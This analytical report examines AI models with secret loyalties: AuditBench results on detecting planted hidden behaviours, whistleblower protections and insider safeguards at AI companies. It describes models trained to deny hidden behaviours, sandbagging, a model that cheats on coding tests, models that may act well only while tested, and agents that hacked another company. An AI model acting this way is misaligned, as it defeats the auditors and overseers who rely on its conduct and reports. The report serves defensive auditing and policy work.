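Other experiments also suggest that questioning is not enough. In a later game, some models deliberately did badly on tests, and auditors with no access to the models' internals could not identify which ones. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that test models with a planted loyalty have passed audits that relied on questioning alone.

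### A benchmark for auditors

Auditing games with human teams are slow, and a team can't repeat one because it already knows the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can repeat an investigation as often as needed. The researchers built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained the models not to confess. Some of the behaviours were fairly harmless, such as becoming more cheerful as a conversation went on, but one was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

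The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned the suspect model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another AI model judged any of them correct. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each suspect and each set of tools.

| What the auditor could do besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
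| Give the model raw text to continue, using a helper model to write many openings | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's messages, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
| Write the first words of the model's answer, with the same kind of help | 51.6% |
| Read transcripts and summaries from Petri, an automatic testing program | 30.9% |
| Adjust the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

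Without the helper model, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the auditor seldom used them or used them badly. In two-thirds of the runs where the auditor could have given the audited model raw text to continue, it never did.

Some tools made the auditor less effective. Models adjusted to be more honest often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on these false reports. When the auditor had Petri's summaries, it explored less on its own and missed behaviours it would otherwise have found.

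The suspect model's training affected the auditor's success even more than the choice of tool did. Some models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, others from example conversations, and their training against confessing was either weaker or stronger. Across all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat.

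Even these figures overstate the auditor's ability, because it had ten guesses and somebody else knew the answer. In a real audit, investigators would still have to find out whether any of the ten guesses was right. Repeating the audit would help with some models but also produce more false leads.

### What an auditor needs to succeed

Anthropic's teams did well when they could look inside the model, but in AuditBench the tools for examining a model's internals did worse than clever prompting. The AuditBench auditor's lack of access to training data may partly explain the difference. The prompting techniques that worked best partly made up for this lack by getting the model to reproduce text similar to its training data. If so, training data may be more useful to an auditor than the weights, at least until there are better tools for reading weights.

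Ordinary customers often can't use those prompting techniques either, since many companies let them send messages only in the normal chat format. An outside tester with a standard account may therefore have fewer ways to test the model than the AuditBench auditor, even though neither can look inside it.

Reading the training data may not be enough either. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that a model can pick up traits from data that looks innocent. And if the suspect is an executive, the auditors need a way to know whether they have received all the data.

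An auditor can also have good evidence and fail to think of the right explanation. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it was easy to check a suspicion but hard to come up with the right one. One of their models cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the specific tests it had been given. A tool that examined the model's internal activity pointed to programming competitions, but the auditor asked the model general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating. In another case, the auditor read direct descriptions of the model's growing cheerfulness and mistook it for flattery.

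A hidden loyalty is much easier to find when the auditor knows whom it might favour. One AuditBench behaviour resembles a simple loyalty: the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, because it had no reason to claim to work there. But when the auditor had the model write the user's messages, many of these users said they were from Anthropic. The auditor then tried claiming different employers, and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

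An auditor who suspects a particular principal can run a controlled comparison, as *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends. The auditor gives the model pairs of requests that differ only in whether they involve the suspected principal or someone similar. *Corporate Loyalty* uses this design, with the model's maker as the suspected principal and other AI companies as the controls. In the case of the Saudi flyers, the Thai king was the control.

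The number of comparisons an auditor needs depends on how strongly the model favours its principal. Suppose a model sides with its principal in 55% of pairs, when an unbiased model would do so in 50%. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm needs about 780 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting this bias. Testing that many pairs is easy for one suspected principal and feasible for the 25 or so most likely ones. But if the loyalty affects only one conversation in 10,000, there is about a 93% chance that 780 pairs would never trigger it.

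### How far small test cases speak for frontier models

Researchers planted all of these aims by briefly training a model that already worked. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that such training changes only a small and fairly readable part of a model. An aim that develops gradually over a whole training run could be spread more widely and be harder to find. The test cases are therefore probably a reasonable stand-in for an employee who tampers with a model shortly before release, but they are a much worse one for a chief executive who controls the process from the start.

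Frontier models are harder to audit in other ways too. The AuditBench models had learned to deny their hidden behaviours, but there is no evidence that they planned around the audit, whereas a more capable model may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Frontier models also know a great deal about every plausible principal, so an auditor who finds strong internal activity whenever someone mentions a president still has to work out whether it reflects loyalty or just knowledge.

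Auditors should improve as well. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the study began, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of their tools. A frontier developer could also give its auditors far more computing power than an academic group has. It isn't clear which side will improve faster. Most of AuditBench's main results come from a single base model, so they can't show how detection changes with model size.

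Another gap is that every AuditBench model has a hidden behavior, so the benchmark measures how often an auditor finds a real problem but not how often it raises a false alarm. A company is unlikely to delay a release because of an auditor that constantly raises false alarms.

As a rough illustration, suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a secret loyalty and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor would detect a real loyalty 87% of the time, about the best that any tool achieved on any group of AuditBench models, a clean result lowers that chance to 0.7%. At the 22% success rate for the hardest group, a clean result lowers the chance only to 3.9%.

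## What employees disclose, and what protects them

AuditBench's auditors found hidden behaviours much more easily once they knew what to look for. In a real company, an employee who helped train the model may be able to tell auditors this. Insiders can therefore provide evidence of hidden agendas as well as cause them. So far their best-known disclosures have been about safety and how companies treat their staff, and none describes a secret loyalty or a covert funder.

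### From secret contracts to open letters

In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, even using public facts. According to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreements also forbade signers from mentioning that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. This is the best established of the disclosures because the terms were in writing and the company admitted to them.

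A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the risks that worried them came from legal activity. They were right, as anyone could confirm by reading the laws. They also wrote that companies had important information about risks that they had not shared with the public, but gave no examples that readers could check. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously.

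"Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026, asks the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case the world ever needs them. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies that build frontier models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported more than 1,200 by the next day. Signing took much less courage than in 2024, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed too, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a supportive statement from OpenAI in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter is good evidence that many people who build AI want a way to slow it down. It discloses nothing about any particular model, and it can't show what share of staff agree, since those who disagreed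 had nothing to sign.

TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed another letter in 2026, "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their companies to resist Pentagon pressure to loosen limits on military use. It also gave an opinion on a dispute that was already public.

Individual accounts can be more revealing but are harder to check. More than two dozen sources spoke to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, about the growing gap between AI's power and people's ability to control it. With that many sources, the fear is probably real. It is harder to tell whether the fear is justified, because outsiders can't test a model that a company hasn't released, and colleagues may be repeating one another's impressions.

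Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). His resignation post, which had more than 115 million views, warned that AI could end humanity. Giving up the shares is a good reason to think he was sincere. But his warning was general, and his sincerity doesn't make it more likely to be true.

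Outsiders sometimes cannot tell a whistleblower from an insider threat. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers and said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for outside evaluators investigating how OpenAI's agents hacked another company, Hugging Face. Another, Mikita Balesni, says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. All three deny going beyond their jobs. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), the source of these details, is an opinion piece whose three authors include people who help AI whistleblowers. It presents the firings as proof that companies can't police themselves. That may be right, but OpenAI has not published its evidence, and sharing confidential material without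 permission would be a real offence at most companies.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, has documented six AI insiders who raised concerns under their own names and 16 who did so anonymously. It found that anonymous accounts to journalists have recently become much more common than public ones. Anonymity makes speaking up safer, but makes the claims harder for readers to judge.

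### Who exposes corporate fraud

Research on other industries gives some idea of how often AI employees might expose wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the stock market regulator (7%). Journalists and industry regulators each exposed 13%.

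Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that their employer had responded by firing them, pushing them out or significantly changing their duties. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that whistleblowing harmed the person's career in 43–57% of its cases, which came from 15 industries. Four of the 30 whistleblowers received death threats. More than 90% were insiders, and about four-fifths of those were mid-level employees or executives, so the people who come forward often have something to lose.

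Money seems to make employees more likely to expose fraud. Among the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, employees exposed 41% of those in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. American law lets someone who exposes fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, and the government pays for a lot of health care. The industries differ in other ways too, but the gap is large. Employees at AI companies usually have a financial reason to stay silent, because much of their wealth may be in shares that fall in value if a scandal breaks. The same law could in principle reward an employee who proved that a company had knowingly sold the Pentagon a model that did not meet the terms of the contract.

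*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), also by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors and faced much closer scrutiny, so the paper compared them with other companies. Nobody has a separate estimate of *p* like this for AI companies. Hidden changes to a model probably come to light less often than fraud, because fraud usually leaves false figures in accounts that an outside auditor is legally required to examine.

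### Whether AI staff trust their reporting channels

Most people complain inside their organisation first. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2021 report, cited in AIWI's *AI Companies*, three-quarters of those who received awards from the agency's whistleblower programme had done so. The people who run a company's internal reporting channel are therefore likely to get the first chance to deal with a problem or bury it.

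AIWI, a whistleblower charity, interviewed current and former insiders at frontier developers and found that many didn't know, understand or trust their company's whistleblowing system. To explain their distrust, one said they expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal if they reported a concern, and a former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone took the whistleblowing training. AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, and those willing to talk to it may be unusually distrustful.

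*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in a meeting about a concern because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing shares. But the question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so someone who didn't point out an exaggerated sales claim would count. The headline that 82% "stay quiet on safety" therefore goes too far. "AI workers" could also include many people outside the frontier developers.

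Such a figure also depends heavily on who answers. Suppose 10% of people who have kept quiet fill in a survey like this, but only 3% of those who haven't. A result of 82% would then mean the true share was about 58%, which is still more than half.

AIWI has designed a more focused survey, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks what stops them from speaking up and how their companies handle concerns. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI doesn't collect IP addresses. To screen out impostors, it uses trusted recruitment channels and questions that only insiders should be able to answer. These checks will probably work better against casual impostors than against a company trying to improve its own results, but more intrusive ones would scare off the people whose answers matter most.

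Outsiders have had little chance to judge the whistleblowing channels. *Call on AI Companies* reports that in mid-2025, five of the six developers AIWI examined had not published their whistleblowing policies. Only OpenAI had, after the row over its exit agreements, and it announced a revised version in January 2026. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, which would also defend the company against the complaint. Companies have told the Future of Life Institute that staff can also go to board members, ethics officers or outside third parties. But a list of channels doesn't show whether anyone uses them, and AIWI found that none of the six developers published outcomes, such as how many people had left after making a report.

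### What the law protects in December 2026

American whistleblower protections depend on where people work and what they report. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Most private-sector staff are protected only if they report particular kinds of lawbreaking, such as corporate fraud. New York is an exception because its law also covers reports of serious dangers.

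California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, was the first state law written for frontier AI. It protects every employee of a frontier developer who reports a breach of the law, including false statements about how the company manages catastrophic risks. Only employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents are also protected if they report a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken a law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this group could be most of a company's technical staff or only part of its safety team, and that a court may have to decide. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, early drafts also covered contractors. The final law leaves them out, even though companies often hire them to test models.

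The definition of catastrophic risk covers hidden agendas poorly. The danger must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also help to make a weapon of mass destruction, commit a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control. LawAI concludes that the definition excludes a cyberattack or murder that a person directs a model to commit, whatever the scale. A chief executive who gave a model a secret loyalty would presumably be directing it, so the definition may exclude crimes it committed for them.

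An employee who found such a loyalty might do better to report that the developer had broken its own published rules. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes, including changes by insiders, and to follow what they publish. Any employee may report a breach. But if the chief executive approved the change, the company could argue that it was authorised.

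The law also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and must share reports with its directors every quarter, except with any director accused in the report. If the company retaliates, the employee can sue for damages and ask a court to stop it. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove that it would have acted the same way without the report. State officials can also fine the company, but only up to $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

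Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. According to Longterm Wiki, this protection applies from August 2026, and the EU's AI Office launched an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. The directive covers far more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, job applicants, shareholders and relatives who might suffer retaliation. It also protects some public disclosures. A person who has reported to the authorities can go public if the authorities don't take appropriate action, usually within three months, or can go public at once if there is an imminent danger to the public. But the report must concern a breach of EU law, so a danger that the Act doesn't address may not qualify.

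The US AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of the gap in federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and 22 groups later backed it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that the bill was still in committee in June 2026. That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the bill's best chance of reaching a vote. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions.

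| | California's SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees of frontier developers. Only some of them for catastrophic risks | Workers, contractors, applicants, shareholders and others | AI company employees. The defence bill version adds contractors |
| What they may report | Breaches of law and catastrophic risks | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of law, security flaws, and substantial and specific dangers |
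| To whom | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the company | The company, national authorities, the AI Office, and sometimes the public | Congress, the Justice Department, federal regulators and people in the company |
| Remedy | Damages and court orders | Compensation and interim relief, under national law | Reinstatement and double back pay |

The proposed federal standard would work better than California's for reporting a hidden loyalty, because an employee could report a danger to national security without estimating likely deaths or identifying a broken law.

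### An engineer on a classified project

Suppose an engineer at a San Francisco AI developer holds a Top Secret clearance and helps adapt a model for a military network. She compares two saved copies and finds that somebody trained the model further after its safety tests. The newer copy accepts one senior official's instructions without the checks it applies to everyone else's. The project's paperwork doesn't mention the change. It could be a secret loyalty, or a feature the Pentagon requested in a document she isn't cleared to read.

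She could start with her manager, who may have an innocent explanation or may have ordered the change. She could also use the company's anonymous channel, but if the people who run it don't have the right clearance, she can tell them almost nothing. And if only eight people can see the training records, her report won't stay anonymous for long.

Reporting to California's attorney general would help little here, because telling an uncleared state official about the model could be a federal crime and SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. European law is no more helpful. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, and the whistleblower directive doesn't change the rules on classified information.

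The Pentagon's inspector general, an internal watchdog with cleared investigators, is probably her best choice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that public-sector protections sometimes extend to private employees when the government buys AI. Here, section 4701 of Title 10 of the US Code protects defence contractors' staff who report lawbreaking or abuse of authority related to a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. If the company punishes her, the inspector general normally has 180 days to investigate. The Pentagon can then order the company to reinstate her with back pay. If the Pentagon refuses, she can sue the company.

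She should describe where the two copies are stored and not take them home. Removing classified files would expose her to prosecution, and the inspector general can demand the originals. Describing the location lets her lawfully point investigators to the evidence, which matters because suspicion alone achieved so little against Crypto AG.

The Pentagon's agreements of July 2025 are exempt from most procurement rules, so a company might argue that section 4701 doesn't apply to them. If the customer is an intelligence agency, a different law applies. It lets an employee take an urgent concern to that agency's inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible, and then to the intelligence committees of Congress. But she generally can't go to court to enforce her protection against retaliation.

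Congress is the natural place to go if she suspects that the Pentagon itself ordered the change. Members of the armed services and intelligence committees can receive classified information, but only a few may know the details of the most restricted programmes, and their staff may not. She would need to find out who is cleared without revealing why she is asking.

She could also lose the clearance she needs to do her job. Since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), American courts have mostly refused to review the merits of decisions to revoke a clearance. Congress banned retaliatory revocations in 2014, but appeals stay within the executive branch. A journalist could publish her story, but giving classified information to the press is a crime, and she could not count on a public-interest defence.

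### Whether more disclosure would help spies

A reasonable objection is that every new reporting channel gives foreign intelligence services another way to obtain secrets. A spy could encourage an unhappy engineer to "blow the whistle" to a fake charity, or could get a job in the office that receives the reports. Limiting reports to cleared people would not have stopped Klaus Fuchs, a spy who had clearance. Companies have a similar worry about trade secrets.

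Confidential channels to cleared recipients avoid most of this danger because the secret goes to a few vetted people and not to the public. By Grimes's formula, adding 20 cleared investigators to 1,000 people who already know about a project raises the chance of a leak within ten years by less than one percentage point, even at his highest leak rate. The formula doesn't account for the fact that an office with reports from many projects is a more valuable target than any single engineer. Such an office should therefore keep different projects' reports on separate systems and let few people read reports from more than one project.

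American law already uses this approach for trade secrets. Since 2016, employees have been immune from liability under trade secret law when they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected breach of law. The EU directive gives similar protection to people who report through its channels.

People who receive a confidential disclosure may not protect its source. In 2002 William Binney and other former National Security Agency staff complained to the Pentagon's inspector general about waste on a surveillance programme called Trailblazer. Thomas Drake, who still worked at the agency, served as a witness for the investigators. The inspector general's report largely supported the complaint. In 2007 FBI agents looking for the source of a newspaper leak searched the homes of the complainants and Drake, and in 2010 prosecutors charged Drake under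 the Espionage Act. The case collapsed the next year, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. John Crane, a former official in the inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues there had helped identify the complainants to the Justice Department. An engineer who knows this history might well stay silent, or go to a journalist instead, which people worried about spies should want least.

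## Safeguards inside AI companies

An employee can report a secret change to a model only if she finds out about it. Good internal safeguards make it hard for one person to change or copy a model alone, and they leave a record when someone tries. They work best against ordinary staff, because executives can often waive them.

### An executive's unlogged request

Suppose the head of research at a frontier developer wants the next model to soften its criticism of a large investor. He asks an engineer to add 300 example conversations to the post-training data, tells her they are for a confidential customer, and asks her to leave them out of the change log.

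The executive can't edit the data himself because the company limits each person's access to what their job requires. He has to ask the engineer whose job is to edit it, which makes her a witness. The same rule stops a curious product engineer, or a thief with a salesperson's password. It doesn't stop the engineer who edits the data, and it fails if the executive can order the IT department to give him an account.

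Under a two-person rule, the system blocks a change until a second authorised person approves it. This is a good defence against a lone saboteur, but its value against an executive depends on who the second person is. If each approver has a 50% chance of refusing an improper request, two who decide independently will block it 75% of the time. Two who both need the executive's support for promotion may give the same answer, in which case the second adds little. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard that security staff at AI companies helped to develop, cites NIST guidance that suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. An approver from outside the research department would probably help more.

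No one can leave the change out of the log if the storage system writes the log itself. Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once storage, where people can add records but can't edit or delete them. They also recommend regular checks using a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. The executive would then have to ask someone to switch off the logging, and that request is much harder to justify as customer confidentiality. Logs can also help catch thieves who try to hide what they did, but someone has to review them sooner than Google reviewed Linwei Ding's.

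Provenance records list where each training example came from and how anyone has since edited it. The 300 conversations would have no matching customer contract, and a checker could notice this without judging the text, which is useful because poisoned text can look harmless. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack, Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when given an exact description of the attack. But if the engineer labels the conversations with a real customer's name, the records will look complete, and a checker would have to call the customer to discover the deception.

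Signed checkpoints are copies of a model that developers save during training and digitally sign. They protect against an insider who swaps the real model for a poisoned one. The executive's model would still pass this check, because it came out of the normal process and has a valid signature.

Signatures could still help afterwards if each one also covered a list of the training data, since investigators could then tell which models had learned from the 300 examples. They would need to know this because, as Reese and colleagues found, removing a hidden behaviour from a finished model without damaging it is still an unsolved problem. Complete records would be expensive, however, because a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, and saving it at each of 100,000 training steps would take 200 petabytes. Banerjee and Aarne think a practical method needs more research.

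Staff vetting would probably miss the executive too. The draft standard sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the US government's form for security clearances, and for the top two levels the company also interviews the person and their references. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From the third level up, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. These rules could expose an applicant with a false identity, or an employee who, like Ding, secretly runs a company abroad. They would probably not expose an executive who has a clean record and wants to please an investor.

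An engineer asked to change training data outside the normal process needs a safe way to refuse. A company rule could forbid anyone, including the chief executive, to make such changes, and could give the engineer someone to tell. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously, either to the officer who oversees it or to an executive who doesn't work under that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no matching provision for complaints about the chief executive, although the board gets quarterly updates on all reports.

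In the same policy, Anthropic recommends much stronger rules for every frontier developer once AI can automate AI research, including controls that restrain insiders "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic says it can't commit to following this advice alone.

The company itself plans to reach a state it calls "eyes on everything", in which it would keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff and for training data that conflicts with the published principles for its models. Such a system might detect the 300 conversations even if the engineer stayed silent. How well it would work against an executive would depend on who sees the alerts and who can switch it off.

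### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) introduced the scale commonly used to rate how well model weights are protected. It defines five security levels (SL) by the strongest attacker that a system could probably withstand, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. For the report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier companies.

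| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some measures that affect insiders | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, basic training | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Logs of all sensitive actions, but the level isn't designed to stop insiders | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access to the weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme | 2 |
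| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, occasional tests of employees' integrity, vetting of investors | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone, weights on an isolated network | 8 |

A company at SL2 could lose its model to an unhappy engineer despite having excellent passwords and encryption. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level. From SL3 upwards, staff work with the weights through software that makes copying difficult. The hardware limits at SL4 work even if that software fails. If no more than one megabyte a second can leave the room, copying a two-terabyte model takes at least 23 days, which gives guards and monitoring systems time to notice.

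RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it. The draft standard is meant to give companies the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. Under the draft, only people with the highest internal clearance may enter the most secure areas unescorted, and two of them must be there at all times. Even so, Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough against such an attacker.

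RAND's scale measures protection against the theft of weights but not against tampering, so a company could reach SL5 while its chief executive secretly retrained the model. Banerjee and Aarne point out that nobody has drawn up equivalent levels for protecting model integrity, though the draft standard includes integrity among its aims. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends its earlier work to research ideas, defining five levels of protection and listing 44 ways to steal them.

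### What companies claim to withstand

No leading company appears to have published a rating of itself on RAND's scale. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the draft standard's lead author said this information wasn't public and could only estimate it. The speaker added that developers sometimes still kept model weights on researchers' laptops.

Anthropic has published the most about insiders. It uses its own scale, so its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is not the same as RAND's SL3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced in May that the company was applying this standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The same month, the company narrowed the range of insiders the standard had to protect against. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated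 insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, according to the list of policy changes on Anthropic's website.

Anthropic repeated in February 2026 that its security claims do not cover sophisticated insiders, so they do not cover an employee whom a foreign government has recruited or threatened. "Sophisticated" is also vague. If it includes anyone who understands and can access the systems that run the model weights, the exclusion could apply to hundreds of people.

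By July 2026 Anthropic was recommending security roughly at RAND's SL4 for any developer whose AI can automate AI research, though it does not promise to reach that level itself. When it rewrote its policy in February, it explained that it had hoped to work with governments on safeguards that one company would struggle to achieve alone.

Other companies have mostly just stated their aims. Delaney and colleagues point out that OpenAI's framework for managing dangerous capabilities requires safeguards that are robust to malicious actors "either internal or external". Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 uses RAND's levels as targets for models with certain dangerous abilities. Neither framework shows how well the company would do against a spy on its staff. Anthropic's admission makes it look weaker than its rivals, but it may just be more open about its weaknesses.

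Contractors are another gap in these safeguards. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that about 50,000 people on its human feedback platforms had used its models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this went on for 11 months. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of their checks were too weak to stop even the less capable attackers Anthropic plans for. The disclosure was about weapons, but people on such platforms also supply ratings for post-training, so a company that vets its own engineers carefully may still know very little about the people who help shape its model's behaviour.

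### Telling regulators about insiders

Outsiders could judge these claims better if companies had to support them with evidence. In April 2026, Delaney and colleagues proposed a standard format for reports on the risks of models that companies use internally. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to explain how they manage such risks, but set no minimum standard for the safeguards. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to protect against insider threats. A report in the proposed format would satisfy all three, and in several places would include more than the law requires.

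The company would have to argue that an insider is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and support this with evidence about insiders' means, motive and opportunity.

- **Means:** how much more an internal model helps someone to make weapons or attack computers than public models do, and whether it refuses harmful requests from authorised staff.
- **Motive:** how the company vets people for high-risk jobs, how many employees it has flagged as possible risks, and any breaches of security rules, even innocent ones.
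- **Opportunity:** roughly how many people can use, retrain or copy each model, how the company logs their work, and which actions need several people's approval. The company would also report on tests in which someone plays an insider with a foreign intelligence service's help.

If a major change undermined the argument, the company would have to produce a new report within 14 days. Otherwise it would report every three months and include the strongest arguments against its own conclusions.

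Most of the evidence on insiders would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because a spy could learn what to avoid from a public description of what the monitoring looks for. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of tests in which hired hackers try to break in. Keeping such details confidential is reasonable, but it is hard to see how a spy would benefit from knowing that a company has an insider-threat programme, or that an outside expert found it adequate.

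The proposal is better suited to catching misuse and theft than to catching a request like the executive's. Someone who adds 300 conversations to a dataset doesn't need help from an internal model, so the evidence on means would be reassuring but irrelevant. The evidence on opportunity would be more useful, because it covers approvals for changing a model. No item specifically covers which executives can override those approvals, but a regulator could easily add one.

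### Whether insider-threat programmes work

There is little good evidence on how well these measures work. US agencies that handle classified information must have insider-threat programmes, and the government continuously vets cleared staff and monitors what they do on classified networks. Pistillo and colleagues describe this effort as successful, but report no measurement of its effect. It has also clearly failed at times. After Jack Teixeira, a young member of the Air National Guard, posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023, the Air Force's inspector general found that some members of his unit had deliberately not reported all they knew about his suspicious behaviour.

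Counting the spies an agency catches doesn't help much, because nobody knows how many get away.

Retail businesses can measure theft more easily. In *Cleaning House* (2015), the economists Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to spot theft by waiters. The restaurants adopted it at different times, so the study could compare those that had it with those that didn't yet. Identifiable theft fell by about 22%. Most of the change came from existing staff behaving better, not from managers replacing them.

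That is encouraging about opportunists, but a waiter who pockets cash has much less reason to persist than an intelligence officer or a chief executive. The software reported to managers, so the study also provides no evidence about theft by managers themselves.

### What the safeguards cost

Tighter security slows research. According to RAND, SL4 requires companies to sacrifice far more productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Under the draft SL5 standard, researchers could not write and run code interactively on the machines that hold the weights, because the company would have to test and sign every program first. It would also have to use encrypted drives to move large amounts of data between sites. A company could fall behind if it adopted all this and its competitors did not, and Banerjee and Aarne think this kind of friction keeps the industry from adopting many of the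 measures they recommend. But some of those measures, such as putting executives' requests through the same log as everyone else's, take almost no computing time.

Monitoring also produces false accusations. Suppose five of a company's 5,000 employees are malicious, and a system flags 80% of them along with 1% of everyone else. It will flag four guilty people and about 50 innocent ones. According to NIST's guidance, disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often come before insider crimes. They also often come before whistleblowing, so a security team that looks for these signs may investigate the engineer who objected to the 300 conversations.

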